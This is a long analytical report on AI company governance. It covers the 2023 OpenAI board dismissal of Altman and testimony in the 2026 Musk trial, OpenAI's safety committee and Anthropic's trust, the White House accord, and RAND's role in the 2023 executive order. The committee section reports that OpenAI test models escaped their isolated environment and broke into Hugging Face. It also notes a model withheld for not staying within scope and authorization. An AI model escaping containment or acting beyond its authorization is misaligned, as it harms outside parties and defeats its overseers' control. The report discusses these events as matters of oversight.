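At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with all the directors except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired, according to a post by Brockman that Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The board announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay on as president. Brockman resigned that evening.

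In a short public explanation, the board said it had found, after "a deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications".

Hours after the announcement, executives confronted the directors on another video call. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them they were endangering the company and so violating their responsibilities. Toner disagreed, saying that the board's mission was to make sure that AI "benefits all of humanity" and that destroying the company could be consistent with that. This was a defensible reading of a director's duty under OpenAI's unusual rules, but it was a mistake to say it to executives worried about the company's survival, and people on the call soon repeated it to reporters. Toner later said that a company lawyer had told her she would breach her fiduciary duty if she did not resign at once. She called this an "intimidation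 tactic", according to Fortune.

Over the weekend Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco. He told the New Yorker, whose 2026 investigation the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*, that he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day. On one call the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. "I can't change my personality," he replied, according to people on the call. Altman doesn't remember saying it but hasn't denied it. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which OpenAI relied on for computing power, had begun working to bring him back.

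By Sunday the directors had lost confidence in Murati's willingness to carry out their decision, and that night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, which gave OpenAI's staff another place to work if they left.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees threatened to leave in a letter demanding Altman's return. Eventually 95% of them signed it, including Sutskever, who had delivered the news of the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal to keep his seat. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board.

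### What each side says caused it

Toner didn't explain the decision in detail until May 2024, when she said on The TED AI Show podcast that Altman had spent years "withholding information" from the board and in some cases "outright lying" to it. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested $175 million in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. According to Toner, he had also given them "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company.

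*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes what this last complaint involved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman had not told the board.

In October 2023 two senior executives brought the directors screenshots and other documents. They described a "toxic atmosphere" and used the phrase "psychological abuse", Toner said in remarks quoted by NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired*. They also told the board they didn't believe Altman could change.

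Toner has consistently said that the directors were not trying to slow AI down. A few days after the dismissal, Reuters reported that employees had warned the board in a letter about a research breakthrough called Q*. Toner says the directors knew about the research but never received such a letter, and she calls the story "totally false".

Some of OpenAI's investors blamed the dismissal on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has strongly influenced Open Philanthropy's giving. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruists often worry about advanced AI, and Toner has ties to the movement. This explanation had some support inside the company too. The Wall Street Journal reported that, two days before the vote, Sutskever saw executives in a group chat discuss cutting OpenAI's links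 with effective altruism. But D'Angelo and Sutskever, who were not known as effective altruists, also voted to dismiss Altman, and the documents came from executives.

Altman's explanation is that he and the board misunderstood each other. In court in 2026 he said there had been "a breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion". He has said he did not benefit from the startup fund.

### What the witnesses said in court

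Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. In its second and third weeks, the jury heard from nearly all the main figures in Altman's dismissal.

Murati's recorded testimony came first, on 6 May. She described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" and as "creating chaos" among executives (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's internal deployment safety board, which reviews models before release (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, 2026). Yet Murati had wanted Altman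 to stay as chief executive, and in 2023 she pressed the directors to justify themselves more fully. She thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

The jury watched Toner's and McCauley's depositions the next day. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal, and that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" for problems with his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman, and a culture in which others had begun copying his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

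Sutskever testified on 11 May, confirming that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read out the names of these four witnesses and asked Altman whether he agreed with them, and Altman said he did not. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, adding that he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

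The testimony deserves more weight than the interviews because the witnesses gave it under oath, but all of them had an interest in the dispute. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company. Murati is probably the most persuasive of the four, because she criticised Altman's honesty but also said she had wanted him to keep his job, which helped neither side much. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's launch "without any semblance of board communication". Her account matches Toner's, but she is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies.

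Schizer also gave a legal opinion that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one, a board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming the facts as Molo described them. His reasoning still helps to reconcile Toner's statement that the directors did not dismiss Altman over AI safety with her examples, several of which concern safety reviews. A director can think a model is safe and still be unable to work with a chief executive who gives a false account of how the company checked it.

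The trial didn't settle who was right about November 2023, because on 18 May the jury found, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

### Whether outside experts made the board independent

Senior people at OpenAI trusted the outside directors with complaints they had not taken to Altman, which is good evidence that the outsiders made the board more independent. Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever reaching out to her about his concerns. By Mowshowitz's account, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent his seventy pages of Slack messages in a form that would disappear. Executives had few other people they could go to with complaints about Altman. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo owned no shares in OpenAI, and Altman could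 not end their careers.

Toner's knowledge of AI probably helped as well. A director who knew little about the subject might have accepted, without further questions, the claim that a safety committee had approved three features of GPT-4.

The board had faced a similar demand in 2021. According to the New York Times report that Willison quotes, a senior scientist and other researchers asked the directors to push Altman out, failed, and left to found Anthropic. McCauley was already a director then, and Toner joined later that year. The different outcome in 2023 is only weak evidence that Toner's arrival mattered, because the 2023 complaint came with documents and one of the people making it had a vote.

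The vote count is stronger evidence. Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and Altman and Brockman were never going to vote for it. If a director loyal to Altman had held either Toner's seat or McCauley's, the motion would have failed. If Toner's account is right, Altman's attempt to remove her that autumn came close to preventing his dismissal. It is rarely possible to say so confidently that a decision depended on a particular person from a policy centre. However, D'Angelo's and Sutskever's votes were just as necessary, so the count shows only that the dismissal needed directors willing to oppose Altman, not that they had to come from policy centres.

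### Why the decision didn't last

The case against the board is that, although independent, it knew too little about the company it controlled. The directors were not supervising the company closely, since they learned of its most important product from social media. Toner said in 2025 that board members are poorly placed to judge a company's culture because they aren't "immersed" in it as employees are. This lack of knowledge hurt the board in November 2023, when the directors had to guess how several hundred people would react to losing Altman.

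The directors also had few allies. Murati learned of the decision only the night before, and Microsoft learned too late to prepare for it. Toner has said that the directors kept it secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. She may well have been right, but the secrecy also meant that nobody outside the boardroom was ready to defend the decision on Friday afternoon. Murati and Sutskever, the insiders who had supplied the evidence, did not defend it for long either. Murati wanted Altman back, and Sutskever changed sides on the Monday.

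The directors then failed to explain themselves. They gave staff one sentence about candour, while Altman, a popular chief executive, was calling people all day. According to Shibu, in *Former OpenAI Board Member Reveals Why She Had CEO Sam Altman Fired*, Toner later suggested that so many employees signed the letter because they had been told the choice was between Altman's return and the end of the company. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors' silence was partly a matter of duty, since Toner says she is still bound by confidentiality as a former director. But fewer employees might have signed the letter if they had been able to read in 2023 what Murati and Sutskever said under oath in 2026.

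Blaming all this on the two women's backgrounds would be unfair, because D'Angelo ran a technology company, Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since it began, and neither saw the revolt coming. Running a start-up doesn't seem to teach people how to remove a popular founder any more than knowing about AI policy does.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. It also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI has since answered Toner's public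 criticism by citing the finding that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". This is a weaker rebuttal than it sounds, because Toner had said in her first interview after the dismissal that it was about trust and not safety.

Toner therefore agrees with the review about the cause of the dismissal, and differs from it mainly on whether that cause was sufficient. The review's criticism of how the directors carried out the dismissal is hard to answer. A board can formally override its investors, but OpenAI's staff could resign and Microsoft could hire them, and the directors had no plan for either.

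Removing Altman also led to the departure of the board members who had been most willing to challenge him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. OpenAI later added an AI safety researcher to the board and set up a safety committee.

### Toner after the board

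Toner returned to full-time policy work. In May 2024 she and McCauley wrote in the Economist that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded from their own experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This lesson is more pessimistic than the review's, since it implies that better preparation would have given the directors more time but little else. Two directors who had lost could be expected to reach this conclusion, though the speed of their defeat lends it some support.

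Toner has since turned to how outsiders could oversee AI companies in place of a board. In an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that hardly anyone currently controls these companies. She wants them to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim. Auditors with a right to inspect the companies would have had the information that she and McCauley lacked in 2023. She also said that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed companies such as Google to skip internal safety procedures, much as she and her co-authors had argued in the paper that angered Altman.

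She doesn't favour every restriction that people worried about AI propose. On The Cognitive Revolution, she argued against trying to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. She would rather society prepare during what she calls "adaptation buffers", the time between the first demonstration of a new ability, when it is still expensive, and the point at which almost anyone can afford it.

Toner, who had been interim head of CSET, became its permanent head in June 2026. That August she spoke to the New York Times about AI systems that had hacked other systems and deceived people, and about whether companies can still monitor and control their own models. CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) lists the interview among the centre's press appearances.

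## Expert oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

Toner and McCauley could vote to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but they depended on him to tell them what the company was releasing and how it had checked it. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to hold back individual models. Anthropic gives outsiders less direct power, through a trust that elects a majority of the company's directors and leaves decisions about models to them. Anthropic had already settled on this design three weeks before Altman's dismissal, when its outside lawyers described it in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

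### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. The chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and was the only one of the four members who did research on AI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee that year.

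OpenAI's managers brief the committee on the safety tests for each major model, and the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

At first the committee had this power only because OpenAI's board had granted it. That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may legally weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and about 26% of its value, or $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and set conditions for not objecting to it. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these terms:

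- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving it an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security.
- It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
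- The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the company's directors.

The last term addresses the weakness that hurt the 2023 board, because Kolter doesn't have to rely on Altman to tell him what the directors know. But he still sees only what OpenAI's staff choose to report upwards.

In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. The regulators mainly made that authority harder to remove. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

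### How the committee has used its power

In that 2025 interview Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. He answered the question under oath on 12 May 2026, the day Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said. He added that the committee had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

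Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript in its September report. The testimony is the best evidence so far that an outside expert with a formal role has changed what an AI company did. Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, or for how long, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI gave up anything important. If a delay meant only a week of extra paperwork, the company had little reason to resist it.

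OpenAI's announcement on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker example. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain spoke about the company's own standards and did not mention a request from the committee. OpenAI's managers probably made the decision themselves. They may also have expected Kolter's committee to object, which would mean it had some influence without acting, but no public evidence shows this.

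It is also unknown what part the committee played in the most serious safety failure of that year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of the agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

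The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have stepped in. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told its members about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation. That is a sensible job for it, but its known interventions all concerned finished models, so it may not hear about dangerous models until late in their development.

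Not For Private Gain thinks the committee lacks the means to do better. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". The campaign has opposed the restructuring from the start, but OpenAI could easily answer this criticism by saying who works for the committee.

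The two boards also had almost the same members, and only Kolter sat on the nonprofit's board but not the other. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two directors, including the committee's chair, served only on the nonprofit's board.

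On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the board of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but according to the Foundation he is only a non-voting observer there. His appointment therefore seems to satisfy Delaware, but California asked in its memorandum for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which read literally means someone who was already on the board in 2025.

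Christiano also joined the safety committee, which gives Kolter a colleague who can question the company's technical claims.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust gets its power from a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. Anthropic originally announced that the trustees would use the stock to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number would grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. The trustees also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, and they advise its leaders.

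Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do it. Anthropic didn't expect the trustees to take part in ordinary business decisions. It wanted them to deal with extreme cases, for example by ensuring that its leaders test future models for catastrophic risks and don't put being first to market above everything else.

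In 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Its appointees then held a majority, with four of the seven seats. The other three appointees were Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former official in the first Trump White House.

None of the four came from an AI policy centre or had made a career of studying AI risk. The trustees include people who run think tanks, but they have mostly chosen people who run companies. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Narasimhan, who heads a drug company, knows a good deal about testing products that can kill people, which may be more useful than it sounds. But the committee has nobody who, like Kolter or Christiano, could find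 the flaw in a technical evaluation of a model without help.

### Who can change the trust

The trust's critics have worried most about its amendment rules. Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. The company said that the trust was an experiment and that it might need to correct mistakes.

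Fortune (2026), reporting on an academic paper that compared the two companies, described this as a "kill switch". The paper still rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, though it did not describe the conflict between Anthropic's mission and its investors as solved. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is more sceptical. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the size of the supermajorities, so readers could not judge how easily investors might reach them.

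In October 2026 Anthropic published its filing to sell shares to the public, which raised new questions about who could overrule the trust. The seven co-founders will jointly control one share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

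The trust would still elect most of the board, but its control over the deciding seat is limited. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of press coverage, describes a board of seven on which the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. According to the summary, the founders are likely to control this committee.

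Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, is to sit on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the trust, can elect most of its directors. If both reports are right, the trust's majority lets a founder help choose who fills the seat that completes that majority.

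Mowshowitz, reviewing the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. He concluded that the founders, voting together with employees who hold another special class of shares, can overrule the trust. In his view, the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Public investors will have much less say than either group, so outside shareholders are probably less likely to disable the trust, but the trustees' independence now depends more on the founders.

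### The trustees and the bodies they came from

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have chosen their own successors "in consultation with" the company.

| Trustee | Post on joining | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 to now |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
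| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | 2025 to now |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 to some time before late October 2026, apparently |
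| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 to now |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard | October 2026 to now |

Four of the nine held posts at large Washington or government-linked think tanks when they joined, and their government experience was much of their appeal. Anthropic introduced Fontaine by listing his work for the National Security Council, the State Department, Congress and the Defense Policy Board. Cuéllar had been a California Supreme Court justice and had worked on the state's AI policy, and Anthropic (2026) noted that he had served under three presidents. Bernanke had chaired the Federal Reserve, and Anthropic said he would advise on its economic research.

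*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the most recent appointment. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, Stubbs belonged to one of the teams that discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe. He is also a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence.

Cuéllar's departure from the trust can be inferred from the number of seats. In July Anthropic still named him as a trustee. In October, UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* listed Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as the other members and reported that Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies. The four members and the remaining vacancy account for all five seats, leaving none for Cuéllar. He had left Carnegie for Stanford that summer, as planned, but why he left the trust is unclear.

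The reasons for the two earliest departures are better known because Anthropic explained them on its website, in a passage that the LessWrong post reproduces. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. He stayed on as chief executive of RAND, which was advising the US government on AI that autumn. The advice could affect Anthropic, and he had a say in who governed the company. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that later became CAISI. Testing companies' models for the government would have conflicted with choosing the directors of one of those companies.

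Christiano, by contrast, remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government job he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict, but evaluating models was a large part of his work there, so the government loses much of his usefulness. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) placed the appointment among several that have led critics to accuse AI companies of hiring officials to influence regulation. Nothing public suggests that Christiano joined for that reason.

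The trust has had no AI safety researcher since he left in 2024. Mowshowitz says it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the table supports this description.

### Whether companies can choose their own overseers

At both companies, the people being supervised have influenced who supervises them. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the company is still consulted about new ones. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board appoints the company's board and supplies the safety committee's members, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Experts who want one of these seats therefore have some reason not to seem too difficult.

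The companies reply that they have removed the financial motive. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time. OpenAI's Foundation argues that its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano has a long record of doing that.

These replies are sincere enough, but OpenAI's outside directors had no financial stake in 2023 either, and their decision lasted only five days. Kolter's committee has better access to information than they did, because he attends the company's meetings and a state official can object if OpenAI tries to weaken his role. Its power is also much easier to use, because it can delay one model without threatening the whole company. The trust has a stronger power but is less likely to use it. Its publicly known decisions are all appointments, and replacing Anthropic's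 directors to stop a release would probably cause the kind of crisis OpenAI's directors could not control.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test for Anthropic will come when the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI may face the same test soon, as it is preparing to sell shares to the public. One critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if investors disliked its structure.

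A public body could choose some of the experts instead. The California memorandum allows this to a small extent by letting the attorney general hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions, such as a change of control. On model safety, the state still relies on experts OpenAI has selected.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams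 and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

The accord's commitments are voluntary, and nothing compels a company to keep them, whereas California can take OpenAI to court over the 2025 memorandum. Trump had also dismissed fears that AI could endanger humanity as a "hoax" earlier that month, so it is hard to predict how firmly his officials would respond to a missed deadline.

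The promise still ties the companies' hands a little, in the terms of Toner's 2023 paper, because they made it publicly to a president whose government approves their suppliers' chip exports and buys their products. But this works only if outsiders can see whether a company has kept its word. A safety team is easy to announce, and a company that hires its own auditor has the same advantage over that auditor that critics of the trust and the committee complain about.

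The accord will probably still increase demand for people who understand AI risk, since six of the richest technology companies must find auditors at about the same time. Most of the early work is likely to go to security firms and to engineers who can test models. CAISI is already struggling to recruit such engineers. Policy-centre researchers are better suited to helping write the standards and checking whether a company follows its own safety framework.

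This could leave governments with fewer people to consult. Matheny gave up his seat on the trust because of RAND's policy work, and Christiano now has to stay out of government evaluations because of his seat at OpenAI. An expert who audits one of the six companies will probably face similar limits on advising officials about it.

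## RAND and the 2023 US executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. It required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. RAND says it gave the White House early recommendations for the order, while Politico reported that RAND staff wrote substantial drafts. At the time, Jason Matheny was both RAND's chief executive and a trustee of Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to have to report.

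### How RAND works and who pays for it

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent non-profit two years later. Its researchers are best known for helping American leaders think through nuclear deterrence. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who runs its Global and Emerging Risks division, says that officials after the Second World War had to plan for nuclear weapons before anyone understood their implications, and that officials are in a similar position with AI now.

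Most of RAND's money comes from government contracts. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show $426 million in contracts and grants, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the American part. Nearly two-thirds of the federal contract revenue counted in Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025) came from defence. In one project, the Army asked how to pair soldiers with AI-guided machines. RAND's researchers answered that trust would be the main difficulty and that the Army should start with simple tasks, as it would with a new recruit (RAND, 2025).

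Gifts pay for RAND's work on questions that no agency has asked it to study, which *How We Are Funded* says may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients. Gifts used to be a small part of the budget. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* puts them at $9.9 million in 2020, when RAND was trying to raise $400 million. They reached $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, about a sixth of all revenue that year. RAND records a firm multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it, so the 2025 figure may overstate what RAND can spend annually.

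### What changed under Matheny

Matheny came to RAND from the White House in 2022. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had funded his work at CSET, began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. The notice of the first gift, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), says the foundation was impressed by his earlier work on technology and security. The announced gifts since then are:

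| Date | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Launch of a technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school and a new centre on China |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| July 2024, apparently | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
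| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

These gifts total $32 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes the largest, which RAND received in the month Biden signed the order. The true total is probably higher. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles tax filings, shows $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 alone, at least $9.8 million more than the announced gifts for those years. The difference could be unannounced gifts or money for other RAND research.

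At least four of the six gifts went partly to the training programme, which prepares people to work on technology policy. The research fund pays for analysis that policymakers might need, so the same donor was paying for both the analysts and their studies, as it had at CSET.

RAND now does its AI research mainly in its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND formed CAST from the Technology and Security Policy Center, which had received the $6 million gift, and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. CAST researchers study how to protect frontier models from theft, how much computing power those models need, and how governments could use control of that computing power as a policy tool. They also study whether AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. CAST draws on researchers from across RAND and students from RAND's graduate school, and takes people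 full-time or part-time.

CAST also runs Canary, a project to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, in partnership with METR, a non-profit that develops such tests. RAND's *Canary* quotes Matheny as saying that the project is the first in which RAND has assessed frontier systems while companies were still developing them. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a group of donors who fund large projects together, raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. The remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND. METR announced the money in October 2024, the first month of RAND's 2025 fiscal year, so Canary may explain part of that year's jump in gifts.

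RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* says that much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors". The government chose the question for the Army study and paid for the work, but at CAST, RAND's staff often choose the question, donors pay for the research, and officials get the results free.

### What the order required

The reporting duties were in Section 4 of the order. They applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. A company developing such a model, or showing that it intended to, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about:

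- its current and planned training of such models, and how it was protecting the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), and how the company was guarding them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get the model to do dangerous things, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

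The order set provisional reporting thresholds until the Commerce Department could write its own. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired. The rule covered linked machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster could train a model past the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days.

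No publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the duties were aimed at the next generation of models and the few companies that could afford to build them.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He therefore did not need new powers from Congress, but a later president could also cancel the order's requirements without Congress.

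### Accounts of RAND's part

The earliest account is Matheny's remark to an internal RAND meeting, a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action. The word is vague and could mean only that officials read the analyses, or that they copied paragraphs from them.

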